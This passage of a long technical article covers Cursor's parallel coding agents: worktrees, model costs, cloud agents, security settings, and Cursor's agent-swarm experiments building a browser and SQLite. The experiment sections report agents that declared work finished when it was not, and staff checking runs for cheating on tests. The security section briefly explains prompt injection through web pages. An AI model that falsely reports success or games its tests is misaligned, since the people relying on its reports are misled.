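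That second bug shows why code is still the better choice here. The user could identify the faulty rule, which was to delete every branch containing a certain commit. A programmer can fix such a rule for everyone, whereas rewording an instruction may only make a mistake less frequent.

One user in the April thread suggested letting the model decide when to use a worktree, then having it call a tool that always created the worktree in the same way and moved the session there. This would keep the flexibility Gomes wanted without relying on the model's memory.

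### Several repositories at once

Version 3.2 also added multi-root workspaces, which let one agent work in several repositories. Cursor's *Multitask, Worktrees, and Multi-root Workspaces* describes a workspace as a reusable set of folders, such as the frontend, the backend and their shared libraries.

In the earlier "Cancel order" example, one agent could now write the server code and then build the button to match, so the developer would not have to decide in advance how the two communicate. The developer would still have to merge two pull requests in the right order. At launch, the feature did not work for folders in WSL, the Linux system that runs inside Windows.

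Cursor's staff gave conflicting answers about whether such an agent can also have a worktree in every repository. Cursor 2 did not allow it. In April, staff told a user with separate frontend and backend repositories that `/worktree` now allowed it, and Gomes said the same. But staff said in a later reply in *Worktrees for multi projects?* that worktrees "currently require a single-root workspace" and that creating them in all repositories at once was not yet supported.

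The replies probably refer to different features. An agent following written instructions can run `git worktree add` in as many repositories as it likes, while the built-in feature apparently handled only one:

| Where | One agent in several repositories | A worktree in each of them |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor 2 editor | Yes | No |
| Editor from 3.0, with `/worktree` | Yes | Yes, according to staff in April |
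| Agents Window in 3.0 | No | No |
| Agents Window from 3.2 | Yes | Not yet, according to the later reply |

The more reliable kind of worktree did not cover a whole workspace, so developers who needed one that did had to rely on the model to stay in the right folders. They could avoid this by running one agent per repository, each in its own worktree, but then they again had to coordinate the work between the repositories themselves.

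### Cleanup, and lost work

Each worktree has its own copy of the project's files and usually its own dependencies, so 25 of them at 2 GB each take up 50 GB. Gomes said some people created hundreds. Cursor therefore deletes old ones automatically.

In the spring, Cursor by default checked every six hours and deleted the oldest worktrees if a workspace had more than 20 or if all worktrees together exceeded 50 GB. It kept any less than ten minutes old. Staff explained these rules to a user whose agents' files kept disappearing.

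Version 3.5 changed the count. The default limit is now 25 worktrees for the whole computer, so a developer with three projects, who could previously have kept 60 if they were small enough, has to fit them all into 25. Going over the limit triggers a cleanup immediately. Developers can change both the limit and the interval:

```json
{
  "cursor.worktreeCleanupIntervalHours": 6,
  "cursor.worktreeMaxCount": 25
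}
```

Cursor can now also delete worktrees it did not create, including those a developer makes by hand with `git worktree add`. According to the documentation, Cursor searches its own worktree folder, so worktrees elsewhere on the disk are probably safe, though this isn't explicitly documented.

Git's command for removing a worktree won't delete one with uncommitted changes unless the user forces it. In May, however, Perry-Thistle reported in *Cursor removes active worktree directories and then closes/crashes unexpectedly* that the cleanup in Cursor 3.4 was deleting worktrees in use, even when only one or two were open. Cursor staff reproduced the bug. As a stopgap, they suggested raising the worktree limit to 100, cleaning up once a week and switching off the size limit, but they were not sure this would help.

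The new rules in 3.5 did not end the losses. In *Cursor deletes active git worktree regulary*, a user of July's version 3.11 reported the same problem, and staff replied that the bug from May was still open. Another user had lost data twice and argued that cleanup should never run on a worktree with unsaved changes. Staff pointed to the cleanup settings. The first user had already raised the size limit to 200 GB, and then tried 500 GB.

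Archiving a conversation could also delete work. In the spring, Konkov asked Cursor, in *Cursor should cleanup worktrees if chat was archived*, to remove an archived conversation's worktree if no changes were left in it. Staff said they would probably go in that direction. By August, Cursor was removing worktrees on archiving even when they still contained changes.

One developer lost a worktree with about 60 modified files this way, and then did it again. The developer had pressed Cmd+Shift+E, which opens the file list in the editor but archives the conversation in the Agents Window without asking for confirmation. Restoring the conversation did not restore the files, so the developer had to reconstruct the edits from the agent's transcript. In *Archiving an agent deletes its dirty worktree without confirmation*, staff said this should not happen and advised committing changes before archiving.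 A commit goes into the history that all the worktrees share, so it normally survives when the folder is deleted. Pushing the branch to a server such as GitHub also protects the commit from mistakes on the developer's own computer.

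## Choosing a model for each task, and what it costs

Developers pick a language model for each agent, so three agents working in parallel can run on three different models. The price of a task varies widely between models. Since October 2026, new subscribers also pay extra for any model that does not belong to SpaceX, Cursor's new owner.

### Picking a model

Cursor offers Composer, Anthropic's Claude models (from the large Fable and Opus to the small Haiku), OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, SpaceX's Grok and a few others. Most have several effort levels. At a higher level, the model writes more reasoning, which uses more tokens and usually takes longer. The developer chooses a model and effort level together, such as "Opus 5.5 Medium". Developers can hide unwanted models in the settings.

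For the "Cancel order" feature, a developer might give the backend agent a strong model, because refund mistakes are expensive and hard to spot. The frontend agent could use a cheap, fast model, since a misplaced button is easy to see. Anysphere also mixed expensive and cheap models in an experiment with the database SQLite.

Developers who don't want to choose a model can select Auto. According to Cursor's *Models & Pricing*, individual subscribers get only Auto's Cost mode, which charges for every request as if one of Cursor's own models had handled it. Teams can also use the Balance and Intelligence modes, in which a program called Cursor Router picks a model for each request. If it picks another company's model, the team pays that model's price.

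### Composer

When Cursor 3 launched, the newest Composer model was Composer 2. Anysphere built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Other companies can download an open-weight model and train it further, so Anysphere did not have to train a large model from scratch. Anysphere first continued Kimi's pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for successful attempts.

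Composer 2.5 came out on 18 May, according to *Composer 2.5 Launches in Grok Build, Targets Coding Market* (Hisokawa, 2026). Anysphere added harder artificial tasks to the model's training. In some, the model had to rebuild a feature, and tests determined the reward.

On version 3.1 of CursorBench, Anysphere's own test of coding agents, Kimi K2.5 scored 31.9% in Cursor's table and Composer 2.5 scored 63.2%. If Composer 2.5 is still built on Kimi K2.5, Anysphere's training roughly doubled the score on this test. Digital Applied (2026) points out that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored slightly higher, at 64.8%, although much of the press put Composer 2.5 first. Composer's advantage was its price of $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a tenth of what Opus cost.

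Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, also found Composer 2.5 cheap and fast. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports an average cost of $0.44 per task for Composer in Cursor's terminal program, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at maximum effort in Claude Code. Composer took 6.7 minutes per task, while the newer Opus 4.8 took 8.8 minutes at medium effort and 17.7 at maximum. Composer did better than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their lower effort levels. It also did better than both when they ran in Cursor's terminal program, perhaps because Anysphere had trained it for that harness.

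Composer 2.5 was still the latest version of Composer in November. By then SpaceX had released three Grok models for Cursor. Composer was missing from the current CursorBench table, so developers can't use the table to compare it with this autumn's models.

### Giving several models the same task

A developer who can't decide between models can try several at once. In the editor, the command is `/best-of-n`, followed by the models and the task. Cursor's documentation has this example:

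```text
/best-of-n sonnet,gpt,composer fix the flaky logout test
```

Cursor starts three agents with the same prompt, each in its own worktree. When they finish, a parent agent comments on the results. The developer can pick one result, or ask the parent agent to combine parts of several into a single commit. Cursor doesn't merge anything automatically, so the developer has to apply or commit the chosen version, as with any other worktree.

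Suppose all three agents in this example report that the logout test now passes. Sonnet made the test wait two seconds longer, and GPT made it retry whenever it fails. Composer found that the page shows "You are logged out" before the server has ended the session, and fixed the server. Only Composer fixed the cause, but a developer who looks only at the test results would see three successes. The parent agent may point out the difference, but it is also a language model and can be wrong.

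The developer might then ask for Composer's fix with an extra test GPT wrote. No agent has run that combination yet, so it still needs testing.

Like `/worktree`, the command did not work in Plan Mode at first. One user who had relied on the older version to get several designs for the same page said in a reply to Cursor's announcement that there was no reason to stay without it.

### Scores and costs

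CursorBench gives developers some idea of what each model can do for the money. Cursor designs the test and takes the tasks from real sessions in its product, where requests are ambiguous and involve several files. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, describes CursorBench as an internal evaluation. Version 4.0 added longer tasks, so its scores aren't comparable with those from version 3.1.

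These are some of the results that Cursor published for version 4.1 in November 2026:

| Model and effort level | Score | Average cost per task | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon High | 63.7% | $6.54 | 56 |
| Fable 5.2 Max | 61.3% | $48.11 | 295 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen High | 57.3% | $4.57 | 77 |
| Fable 5.2 Low | 53.4% | $4.26 | 34 |
| Opus 5.5 Medium | 50.0% | $2.85 | 52 |
| Haiku 5.5 Max | 48.4% | $1.14 | 166 |
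| Grok 4.7 High | 46.0% | $6.88 | 84 |
| Sonnet 5.5 High | 43.8% | $1.41 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 40.9% | $7.60 | 100 |

Cursor calculates the costs from each company's published token prices, and warns that small differences in score may mean nothing.

The effort level can affect the bill more than the choice of model. Fable costs eleven times as much at maximum effort as at low effort, and scores about eight points higher. Haiku at maximum effort scores higher than Sonnet at high effort and costs less. But it takes more than three times as many steps, so a developer who is waiting for the answer might prefer Sonnet.

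Although Cursor has an obvious reason to favor its own products, these results don't seem to, since Grok 4.7 costs more than several models that beat it. However, in a note on its CursorBench 3.2 page, apparently about Grok 4.5, Cursor admits that some of the data had ended up in training and that the effect on the score was unclear. Cursor removed the data for later models.

The table also makes OpenAI's models look weaker than they were in November. The only one it includes is GPT-5.6, probably because OpenAI was withholding its newer models from Cursor at the time.

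### Three models or one

At the average costs in the table, running `/best-of-n` with Sonnet 5.5 High, Opus 5.5 Medium and Gemini 4 Hydrogen High would cost $1.41 + $2.85 + $4.57 = $8.83, plus whatever the parent agent uses to read and compare the attempts.

To estimate what that money buys, treat each score as the chance that the model solves the task. If the models fail independently of each other, the chance that all three fail is:

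```text
0.562 × 0.500 × 0.427 = 0.12
```

At least one would then succeed 88% of the time, far more often than any single model in the table. But if their failures overlap completely, Hydrogen solves every task that the other two solve, and the chance of success stays at 57.3%. The developer has then spent an extra $4.26 without improving that chance, and would have done better with Gemini 4 Neon High alone, which scores 63.7% and costs $6.54.

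The real figure is probably somewhere in between. A vague request can mislead all three models in the same way, and Sonnet and Opus may well make similar mistakes because they come from the same company. Cursor publishes only averages, which don't show how often the models fail on the same tasks.

The 88% is only the chance that at least one of the three answers is correct. A developer who picked one at random would be right 50.4% of the time, the average of the three scores, which is worse than using Hydrogen alone. `/best-of-n` is therefore most useful when the right answer is easy to recognise, for instance when there is a good test or the developer can see which page looks best. It is less useful for a large change that someone has to read line by line.

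When a reliable test exists, the developer can spend less by running the models one after another, starting with Sonnet and stopping at the first success. If the models fail independently, this gives the same 88% chance of success for an average of about $4.30, because Opus runs only when Sonnet has failed and Hydrogen only when both have. However, the developer may have to wait for three attempts in a row.

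### SpaceX buys Cursor

In April 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, acquired the right to buy Anysphere for $60 billion. The alternative was to pay $10 billion to work with it, WTOP (2026) reports. SpaceX went public in June and announced the purchase a few days later, on 16 June. It paid entirely in its own shares, according to Fortune (2026). The deal closed on 14 August, according to a regulatory filing cited in Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026).

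Cursor offered a SpaceX model before the two companies' deal closed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5, which SpaceX trained alongside Cursor, was available on all Cursor plans from 8 July, though not yet in the EU. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) records that Anysphere removed Composer 2 from its documentation the same day.

Some users got Grok 4.5 without asking for it. Cursor was running a promotion that suggested the model for new chats, and a bug replaced the model the user had selected. The bug could also turn Grok back on after the user had turned it off. In *Cursor IDE force enabling Grok 4.5 and setting as default model*, Cursor staff said they had withdrawn the promotion and asked users to select their model again. One user did so but still got Grok in place of other companies' models.

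Cursor nearly lost its OpenAI models because of its purchase by SpaceX. On 28 August OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying them on 12 November and would not provide any new ones in the meantime. It said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, because Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, his AI company and now part of SpaceX, had broken them before. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the withdrawal, which analysts at IDC (2026) thought would strengthen Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent.

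Anthropic kept supplying Claude. IDC suggests that it wanted to protect its access to SpaceX's computing power.

OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the product now has the whole GPT-6 family, and that the agreement sets stronger limits on how SpaceX can use the models' output. So developers have kept access to all the main suppliers, but for three months anyone whose work depended on GPT in Cursor had to plan for losing it.

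### What subscribers pay

The purchase has changed prices more than it has changed the choice of models. On 12 October SpaceX's AI division introduced The X Subscription, which combines Cursor with the Grok apps and the social network X. Cursor's documentation listed these plans in late November:

| Plan | Monthly price | Included use of Grok and Composer | Other companies' models |
|---|---|---|---|
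| Free | $0 | Limited | Not available |
| Plus | $8 | Base amount | Not available |
| Premium | $30 | 4 times Plus | Charged separately |
| Super | $100 | 15 times Plus | Charged separately |
| Ultra | $200 | 50 times Plus | Charged separately |

Teams pay $30, $100 or $200 per person for the same amounts, and large companies negotiate a price. The Plus plan has no cloud agents and fixes the models at medium effort, so most people who want to run several agents need at least Premium.

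The included use is a weekly allowance shared with the Grok apps. Each model uses it up at a different rate. When it runs out, the subscriber can wait for the next week, move to a higher plan or buy more with prepaid credit. The price list doesn't include the base amount, so a developer can't calculate in advance how many tasks a plan will cover. Ultra includes twice as much use per dollar as Plus.

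Subscribers pay for Claude, GPT and Gemini from the first request, at the price the model's maker charges, because the allowance doesn't cover them. Teams pay an extra $0.25 per million tokens for most of these models.

A Premium subscriber who runs the three-model comparison therefore pays about $8.83 on top of the $30 subscription. A task with Grok 4.7 costs nothing extra until the weekly allowance runs out. At list prices, Sonnet is much better value, with almost the same score for about a fifth of the cost. But this subscriber pays $1.41 for Sonnet, while Grok appears to be free, which gives people a reason to use SpaceX's models even when a competitor's would do the job better.

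SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) promises at least twice as much coding use as the comparable old plan, but only "with our models". The old plans also included an allowance for other companies' models. It was worth $20 a month on the $20 Pro plan, according to a staff reply in *Question about First-party models pool limits between Pro, Pro Plus, and Ultra*. The old Ultra plan cost $200 and included $400 of use at the model makers' prices, according to Amplifying, a site that compares coding tools.

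Existing customers can keep their old plans, and those who mainly use Claude or GPT probably should. If the old Ultra allowance still applies, they pay $200 a month for $400 of Claude usage. A new customer would pay $430 for the same usage on the cheapest plan that allows it. Customers who are happy with Grok and Composer may well save money by switching to a new plan.

Costs can rise quickly when several agents run unattended. Subscribers can set a monthly limit on spending beyond their plan, and automatic top-ups are optional.

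## Running agents on remote machines

A local agent's language model runs in a data centre, but its commands run on the developer's computer. For a web shop, that can mean running a server, a database, a browser and a set of tests at once. If one agent needs 4 GB of memory for these, three agents need 12 GB, which leaves little for anything else on a 16 GB laptop. Closing the lid also usually stops the agents. Worktrees don't reduce the memory needed or keep agents running when the lid is closed.

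Each cloud agent has its own virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer on a remote server with its own memory, files and network ports. Two cloud agents can therefore both use port 3000, but they can still interfere with each other if they share an outside database.

### Setting up the machine

A new VM is a fairly bare Linux computer. A local agent can use whatever the developer has already installed, but for a cloud agent someone has to set this up again. This setup is called an environment, and according to Cursor's *Cloud Environment Setup* it includes the repositories, their dependencies, start-up commands, network access, and secrets such as passwords and access keys.

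An agent can do most of the set-up itself while the developer watches. Developers who want more control can write a configuration file, `.cursor/environment.json`. A small one might contain:

```json
{
  "install": "npm ci",
  "start": "sudo service docker start"
}
```

Cursor runs the `install` command ahead of time and saves the resulting disk as a Build. Later agents start from that Build. A saved disk has no running programs, so the `start` command launches them each time an agent starts. Here it starts Docker, which many projects use to run their databases.

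An incomplete environment can be hard to spot. Ma writes in *What we've learned building cloud agents* that there is often no error message, only slightly worse work, which people may blame on the model. For example, an agent without the database password might submit its code without being able to run the tests.

Anysphere had trouble with its own code too. Hogan and Saripalli explain in *How we set up our cloud agent environment* that most of the company's developers use Macs, so it first had to adapt its scripts to Linux. Agents still struggled to start the product, because this took many commands with easily confused options. Written instructions helped only a little, but a new program, `anydev`, worked. It starts all the services and restarts long-running ones that fail. Gomes also found program code more reliable than instructions for worktrees.

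### From request to pull request

Suppose the shop's developer asks one cloud agent to build the whole "Cancel order" feature. Cursor starts a VM from the latest successful Build, with both repositories on it. The agent edits the code, runs the tests, starts the site and opens it in a browser. A subagent with its own instructions then clicks through the site and records the screen. Ma explained in May that Cursor used a special subagent because models were not quite ready to operate a computer without this help.

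The agent then pushes its work and opens draft pull requests, with screenshots or a video attached. If the automated checks fail, it tries to repair the code, up to ten times per pull request. According to Cursor's *Capabilities*, only team accounts that use GitHub's own system for running checks get this repair feature. An agent can wait for a colleague's review or an answer in Slack and continue when it arrives. The VM hibernates during the wait, and Cursor eventually deletes it if nobody needs it again.

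Runs that last hours need protection against server failures. In the first version of cloud agents, a single server ran an agent's loop from start to finish. Ma puts the reliability of that early beta at "one 9", or about 90%. Anysphere then moved the loop out of the VM and onto Temporal, a system that records progress and retries failed steps. This raised reliability above 99%, and a run can now continue for days or weeks even if a machine fails.

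Cursor also instructs cloud agents to make more decisions on their own, because an agent that stops to ask may wait hours for an answer. In the earlier shop example, the backend agent asked whether refunds should be automatic. A cloud agent is more likely to decide this itself, so the developer should answer such questions in the original request.

### What a recording can prove

A video is good evidence that, at least once, the program did on the agent's machine what the video shows. That is often all a developer needs to confirm a bug. For example, in *Cursor agents can now control their own computers*, Nelle and Robbins describe an agent that reproduced a security flaw in Cursor's browser and filmed it.

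Showing that a feature always works is much harder. In another example, an agent changed a label to read "No linter errors" or "Found N errors", depending on how many problems Cursor found in a file. The agent tested a file with several errors and a file with none, but not a file with exactly one, where the label would read "Found 1 errors" unless the agent had handled the singular.

The program in the video may also differ from the code in the pull request. One agent had to test a page that was still switched off for users, so it bypassed the switch and restored it before submitting. This was sensible, but the recording could not show whether the switch still worked. The same agent also merged its branch with the latest main code and resolved conflicts. If it recorded the video before that, the video did not show the final version.

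For "Cancel order", a video of a customer cancelling after two minutes would show that the button works and is in the right place. It wouldn't show what happens at exactly 30 minutes, whether the refund reaches the customer, or whether someone could cancel another person's order. The developer needs tests for these and has to read the code.

Hogan and Saripalli exaggerate when they write that agents with recordings can "prove the correctness of their work". They also report that for many tasks Cursor's engineers merge cloud agents' code without downloading the branch. That seems reasonable for a small visual change, especially since the developer can take over the agent's remote desktop and try other cases. The developer can also use the video to quickly notice that the agent has built the wrong thing.

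### Moving a session

Moving a local agent to the cloud makes sense before closing the laptop, or when a long task is slowing the laptop down. Moving the agent back is useful for editing by hand or testing with something only the developer's computer has, such as a phone plugged into it.

The agent's code changes and the conversation move with the session, according to a staff reply in *Can we move from cloud agent to local?*. Installed libraries and running servers are part of the machine, so the agent presumably has to use whatever is on the machine it moves to. A task that works on a laptop can therefore get stuck in a cloud environment that lacks the libraries or servers it needs.

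Truell and Asif promised "seamless handoff" in April, but at first, trying to move an agent to the cloud from the sidebar did nothing. In *Moving Agents to Cloud in Cursor 3 not doing anything*, Cursor staff called this a known issue and advised starting a new cloud agent. In June, Cursor announced that it had made moving agents more reliable.

Moving an agent to the laptop has stayed awkward for longer. The option appears only in the Agents Window, and only if there is already a local agent for the same repository. In *Cloud-origin agents have no "Move to → Machine" option in Agents Window*, a user who had started an agent from Linear could not find the option. Staff told the user to start any local agent in that repository first, which worked. They said nobody was actively working on a more general solution.

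Another user started an agent on a Mac Mini, moved it to the cloud and wanted to continue on a MacBook. Staff explained in *Move Agents to Cloud/Machine doesn't show any option* that Cursor didn't offer this because the original folder was on the Mac Mini. People who use only the old editor can download the agent's branch with Git, but they lose the conversation and have to explain the task again to a new agent.

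A developer can try the result without moving anything, because the Agents Window can open a site running on the cloud machine as if it were running locally. Design Mode works there too.

### New features from May to October

On 13 May, Cursor added cloud environments with more than one repository, according to Build Fast with AI's *Cursor Cloud Agents & Dev Environments* (2026). The update also let teams restore an earlier version of an environment if a change broke it.

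Version 3.7 followed in June. Cursor's *Cloud Environment Setup and Cloud Subagents in Agents Window* promises guided set-up in under ten minutes, though a large company's code may well take longer. The release also let a local agent's user send a single task to a cloud subagent:

```text
/in-cloud find out why the checkout tests sometimes fail
```

The subagent gets its own VM and branch, and the local agent keeps working. With `/babysit`, the developer can ask a subagent to look after a pull request until it is ready to merge.

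In August, Cursor introduced Builds, which reduced the set-up agents do at the start of each session. Cursor's *Cloud Agents Start 3x Faster with Builds* reports that the company's own environments now boot ten times faster and that its agents begin responding three times faster. If an update breaks a new Build, agents keep using the last one that worked.

On 2 September, Cursor expanded its option to run cloud agents on machines the customer manages. The first version had been available since 25 March, according to AI News Hub's *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Cloud Agents to Run AI Code in Private Networks* (2026). By September, cloud agents created more than 60% of the pull requests Cursor merged internally. Pertschuk writes in *Run cloud agents on machines you manage* that a company might want to use its own machines because its agents need direct access to internal services, a Mac for building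 iPhone apps, or a graphics processor.

The customer runs a program called a worker on each machine. The worker connects to Cursor, receives commands such as "run the tests", and returns the results. A developer can connect a personal computer, and a company can set up a pool of machines that grows when many agents are waiting. The customer also has to prepare these machines, because Cursor's environment files and environment-specific secrets don't apply to them.

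Pertschuk explains that with self-hosted machines, the agent loop and the model still run in Cursor's cloud, and that the results sent there may contain code. Cursor may also store the transcripts. Cursor's changelog announcement, *Self-hosted machines*, therefore goes too far in saying that the codebase and secrets "all stay on internal machines". For the same reason, Constantin (2026) points out in *Coder launches Agent Relay with SpaceXAI*, a customer's duties under DORA, the EU's rules on digital resilience for financial firms, still apply. A company that can't let any code leave its network can't use this option.

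On 16 October, Cursor raised the limit to 300 repositories per environment and said that large environments loaded five times faster. In *Cloud Agent Canvases and Environment Improvements*, it also announced a test version of an interface that lets companies create and manage environments automatically. A large company can now give agents access to most of a product without preparing a separate environment for each part, though few teams need 300 repositories for one task.

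### Secrets and network access

A cloud agent can open only repositories that the person who started it can access. An administrator must first connect Cursor to the company's GitHub or GitLab account and choose which repositories to include. Cursor's *Security overview* adds that each agent has its own VM and cannot see another agent's code.

Agents also need secrets, for example to log in to a test site. There are three kinds:

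| Kind of secret | Typical use | What the agent can see |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | The address of a test site | The value |
| Runtime secret | A database password | A placeholder, though programs can use the value |
| Build secret | A key for downloading private libraries | Nothing, because it is available only during the Build |

Hiding a password from the model keeps it out of the transcript and the commits, but the agent can still use it. An agent that never sees the customer database's password could run a program that uses it to delete every order. It is safer to give the agent a test database or a read-only account.

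Cloud agents run commands without asking for approval, and by default they can reach the whole internet. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* warns that this combination risks prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. The agent might then send private code to a stranger. OpenAI's rival product, Codex, has a more cautious default. According to *Agent internet access*, its cloud tasks have full internet access during set-up, but the agent itself has none unless the user allows it.

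Cursor users can restrict agents to a list of approved sites. A team administrator can make this the default, but members can choose a looser setting, and an environment can have its own setting. Only administrators on the Enterprise plan can lock the setting for every member. Cursor argues that an isolated agent with few permissions and a restricted network can be safer than a developer's laptop. That may be true, but a team has to change the default network setting to get that restriction.

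Cursor also lists the draft pull request as a protection, because a person reviews the code before it goes further. This review can stop a harmful change, but it happens too late if the agent has already sent data elsewhere.

Administrators decide whether colleagues may send instructions to each other's agents, which is convenient when someone is on holiday. But the agent still has its creator's secrets, so a junior employee could use it to do things that only a senior colleague is allowed to do. Cursor's *Cloud Agents settings* advises treating this permission as carefully as shared access keys. Enterprise administrators can also stop agents from using the desktop and browser.

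Each extra agent is another program that reads outside material and may hold working passwords. Separate VMs limit the damage if one agent is compromised, but not if ten agents share one powerful password. This sharing is easier to overlook in an environment with many repositories, because the environment's secrets are available for every repository in it. For cloud services such as Amazon's, Cursor recommends temporary credentials, so that stolen ones soon stop working.

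More agents also leave more data behind. Cursor keeps their conversations indefinitely by default, though customers can delete them. It keeps saved copies of the VM's disk, including the code, until they have gone unused for 90 days, and customers can't delete them sooner.

### The October 2026 security incident

On 29 October, Cursor disclosed that someone had put a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace. It published a fuller explanation, *An update on our recent security incident*, on 13 November. The following account is Cursor's own.

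The incident began when Fireworks, an outside company that helped Cursor train and run models, exposed an access key that Cursor had given it. An attacker used the key to copy records of coding-agent sessions. Most of the records were from 2025, and all came from sessions outside Privacy Mode, the setting that prevents Cursor from training on a customer's code. A few records still contained credentials, which gave the attacker access to some of Cursor's business tools.

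Cursor says the records involved fewer than 0.05% of users, and that less than 0.01% of customers had access keys exposed. It gave no total, so the number of people affected can't be calculated from these percentages. From the business tools, the attacker obtained some archived source code, customer support messages, contact details, summaries of some agent conversations, and credentials that users had sent to the support team.

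The malicious extension was available for about 11 hours on 29 October, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. Cursor's *Security notice*, published that day, listed only version 2.1.313, but the November update added version 2.1.312. Someone who checked only for 2.1.313 in October could have wrongly concluded that they were safe. Cursor warned that uninstalling the extension might not be enough and published steps for checking and cleaning affected computers. Anthropic had not published the malicious copy, and Cursor found no fault in Anthropic's own product.

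Cursor lists its production systems, customers' repositories and "Cloud Agents for customer teams" as unaffected. It doesn't mention individual subscribers' cloud agents, though they presumably use the same production systems. Cursor also doesn't say whether the stolen session records came from local or cloud agents. Cloud agents existed for much of 2025, so some of the records could be from them even if the attacker never reached the cloud agent service.

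In response, Cursor stopped using Fireworks to run models and cut off its access to shared data. It replaced the credentials for all its internal systems, rebuilt the extension marketplace and redeployed its production services. It also added automatic searches for secrets in its repositories, extended them to other internal data, and brought in outside investigators. Cursor last saw activity from the attacker on 1 November and says it blocked that attempt.

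## From directing each agent to directing a coordinator

A developer who runs ten agents from the Agents Window still has to write ten sets of instructions, answer ten agents' questions and merge ten branches. In 2026 Cursor began handing this work to agents too. It tried the idea in two large experiments, building a web browser and a database. In September it released Projects, in which the developer talks to one agent that directs the others.

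### The browser experiment

Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, started the browser as a side project in November 2025. Building a browser is a huge job, but published standards describe what it should do, and anyone can see whether a page looks right. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes asking a single agent for a plan and then repeatedly telling it to "keep going". The agent lost track of the work and kept reporting success far too early.

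Lin then tried running many agents at once, all with the same role and a shared file to record who was doing what. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents could not claim the same task. But agents failed to release the lock or tried to use it at the wrong time. Twenty agents got about as much done as one to three, because most were waiting for the lock. A version without locks reduced the waiting but not the confusion. No agent was responsible for the browser as a whole, so they avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes.

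Next, Lin gave the agents different jobs. A planner wrote the plan, a lead agent handed out tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether another round was needed. This worked better, but each round took as long as its slowest worker, and the plan could not change when an agent found a problem halfway through.

Lin therefore let the lead agent do the planning too. It now had to plan, research, hand out tasks, review code and merge the results, all at once. It began to pause at random, do the workers' jobs itself and declare the browser finished when it wasn't.

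The design that worked has planners and workers. A planner is responsible for one area and writes no code. If the area is too large, the planner starts a subplanner for each part. A worker takes a single task, completes it in its own copy of the repository, and sends the planner a report that includes any concerns. Workers don't communicate with each other. In January, Lin demonstrated one group of agents that worked only on page styling, with 9 planners and 111 tasks in progress.

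Lin also removed an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers had to queue for it. Cursor stopped requiring every commit to work, because a single typo could halt the whole system as many agents tried to fix it at once. After that, the code always had some errors, but Lin says their number stayed small and steady.

The final system ran for a week without human help. At its peak, about 2,000 agents were working at once, roughly 300 on each machine, Lin told Willison (2026) in the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender*. Nobody could correct the agents' course during a run, and Lin could only stop them.

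The agents wrote more than a million lines of code, according to Cursor's January announcement, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Many readers were sceptical. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, noted that the project was failing its own automated checks and had no instructions for building the browser. Cursor fixed this within days. In the interview, Lin showed the browser opening Wikipedia and CNN. The pages were usable but slow, and JavaScript, which most modern sites need, did not work. An agent had switched it off because other agents were still writing it.

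The agents were supposed to build everything from scratch, but they used an existing library to arrange elements on the page. Lin blames the instructions, which did not say which libraries were allowed. An omission like that does more harm when agents work unsupervised for a week, because they keep building on the resulting mistake.

### SQLite from its manual

In July 2026 Cursor compared the January system with a redesigned one. Each had to rewrite SQLite, a small database program built into many apps, in the programming language Rust. The agents had SQLite's 835-page manual, but no source code, tests, working copy of SQLite or internet access.

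Cursor scored the results with a test suite it never mentioned to the agents. The suite sends the database millions of queries with known answers, and the score is the share the database answers correctly. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin adds that Cursor staff checked each run afterwards for cheating and for code that worked only on cases the tests covered.

Cursor tried four combinations of models:

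| Planners | Workers | Final score, new system | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 100% | $10,565 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 100% | In between |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | 100% | In between |
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | 100% | $1,339 |

After four hours, the new system scored between 73% and 85%, and the old one between 11% and 77%. The new system was ahead with every combination. The difference was largest with Grok, where the new system reached 80% and the old one became so disorganized that Cursor paused it before two hours had passed.

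With more time, the old system also reached high scores: 97% with Opus and Composer, and 100% with Fable and Composer. But with Fable, it needed 64,305 lines of code for the database engine, while the new system reached the same final score with 9,908. People maintaining the program would much prefer the shorter version.

The workers account for most of the difference in cost. They cost $9,373 on GPT-5.5 and $411 on Composer. That leaves $1,192 for planning with GPT-5.5 and $928 for planning with Opus. Lin's explanation is that only a few decisions in a large project need the best model. Once a planner has turned the goal into detailed instructions, a cheap model can follow them.

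The run planned by Fable was much more expensive than the one planned by Opus because its workers used several times as many tokens. Fable costs about twice as much per token as Opus, but it planned so briefly that the planning itself cost slightly less. Perhaps the short plans left more for the workers to find out, but Lin doesn't say so.

### Separate contexts

A model's context is the limited amount of text it receives at each step, including the conversation so far. An agent that builds a whole database alone has to keep the overall goal in its context while it works on, say, sorting text. The longer it works on sorting, the more its context fills with sorting code and error messages. Lin thinks this is why single agents drift during long jobs.

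In Cursor's system, most of that detail never enters a planner's context, because the planner doesn't write code. A worker has only its own task and can use its entire context for it. Lin suspects that this separation matters more than the number of agents working at once, and that it therefore helps with medium-sized jobs too.

The experiment can't confirm this, because the old system also had planners and workers, and Cursor changed many other things between the two versions, including the instructions and the way agents merge their changes. To learn which change helped most, Cursor would have to test them one at a time.

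### Collisions between agents

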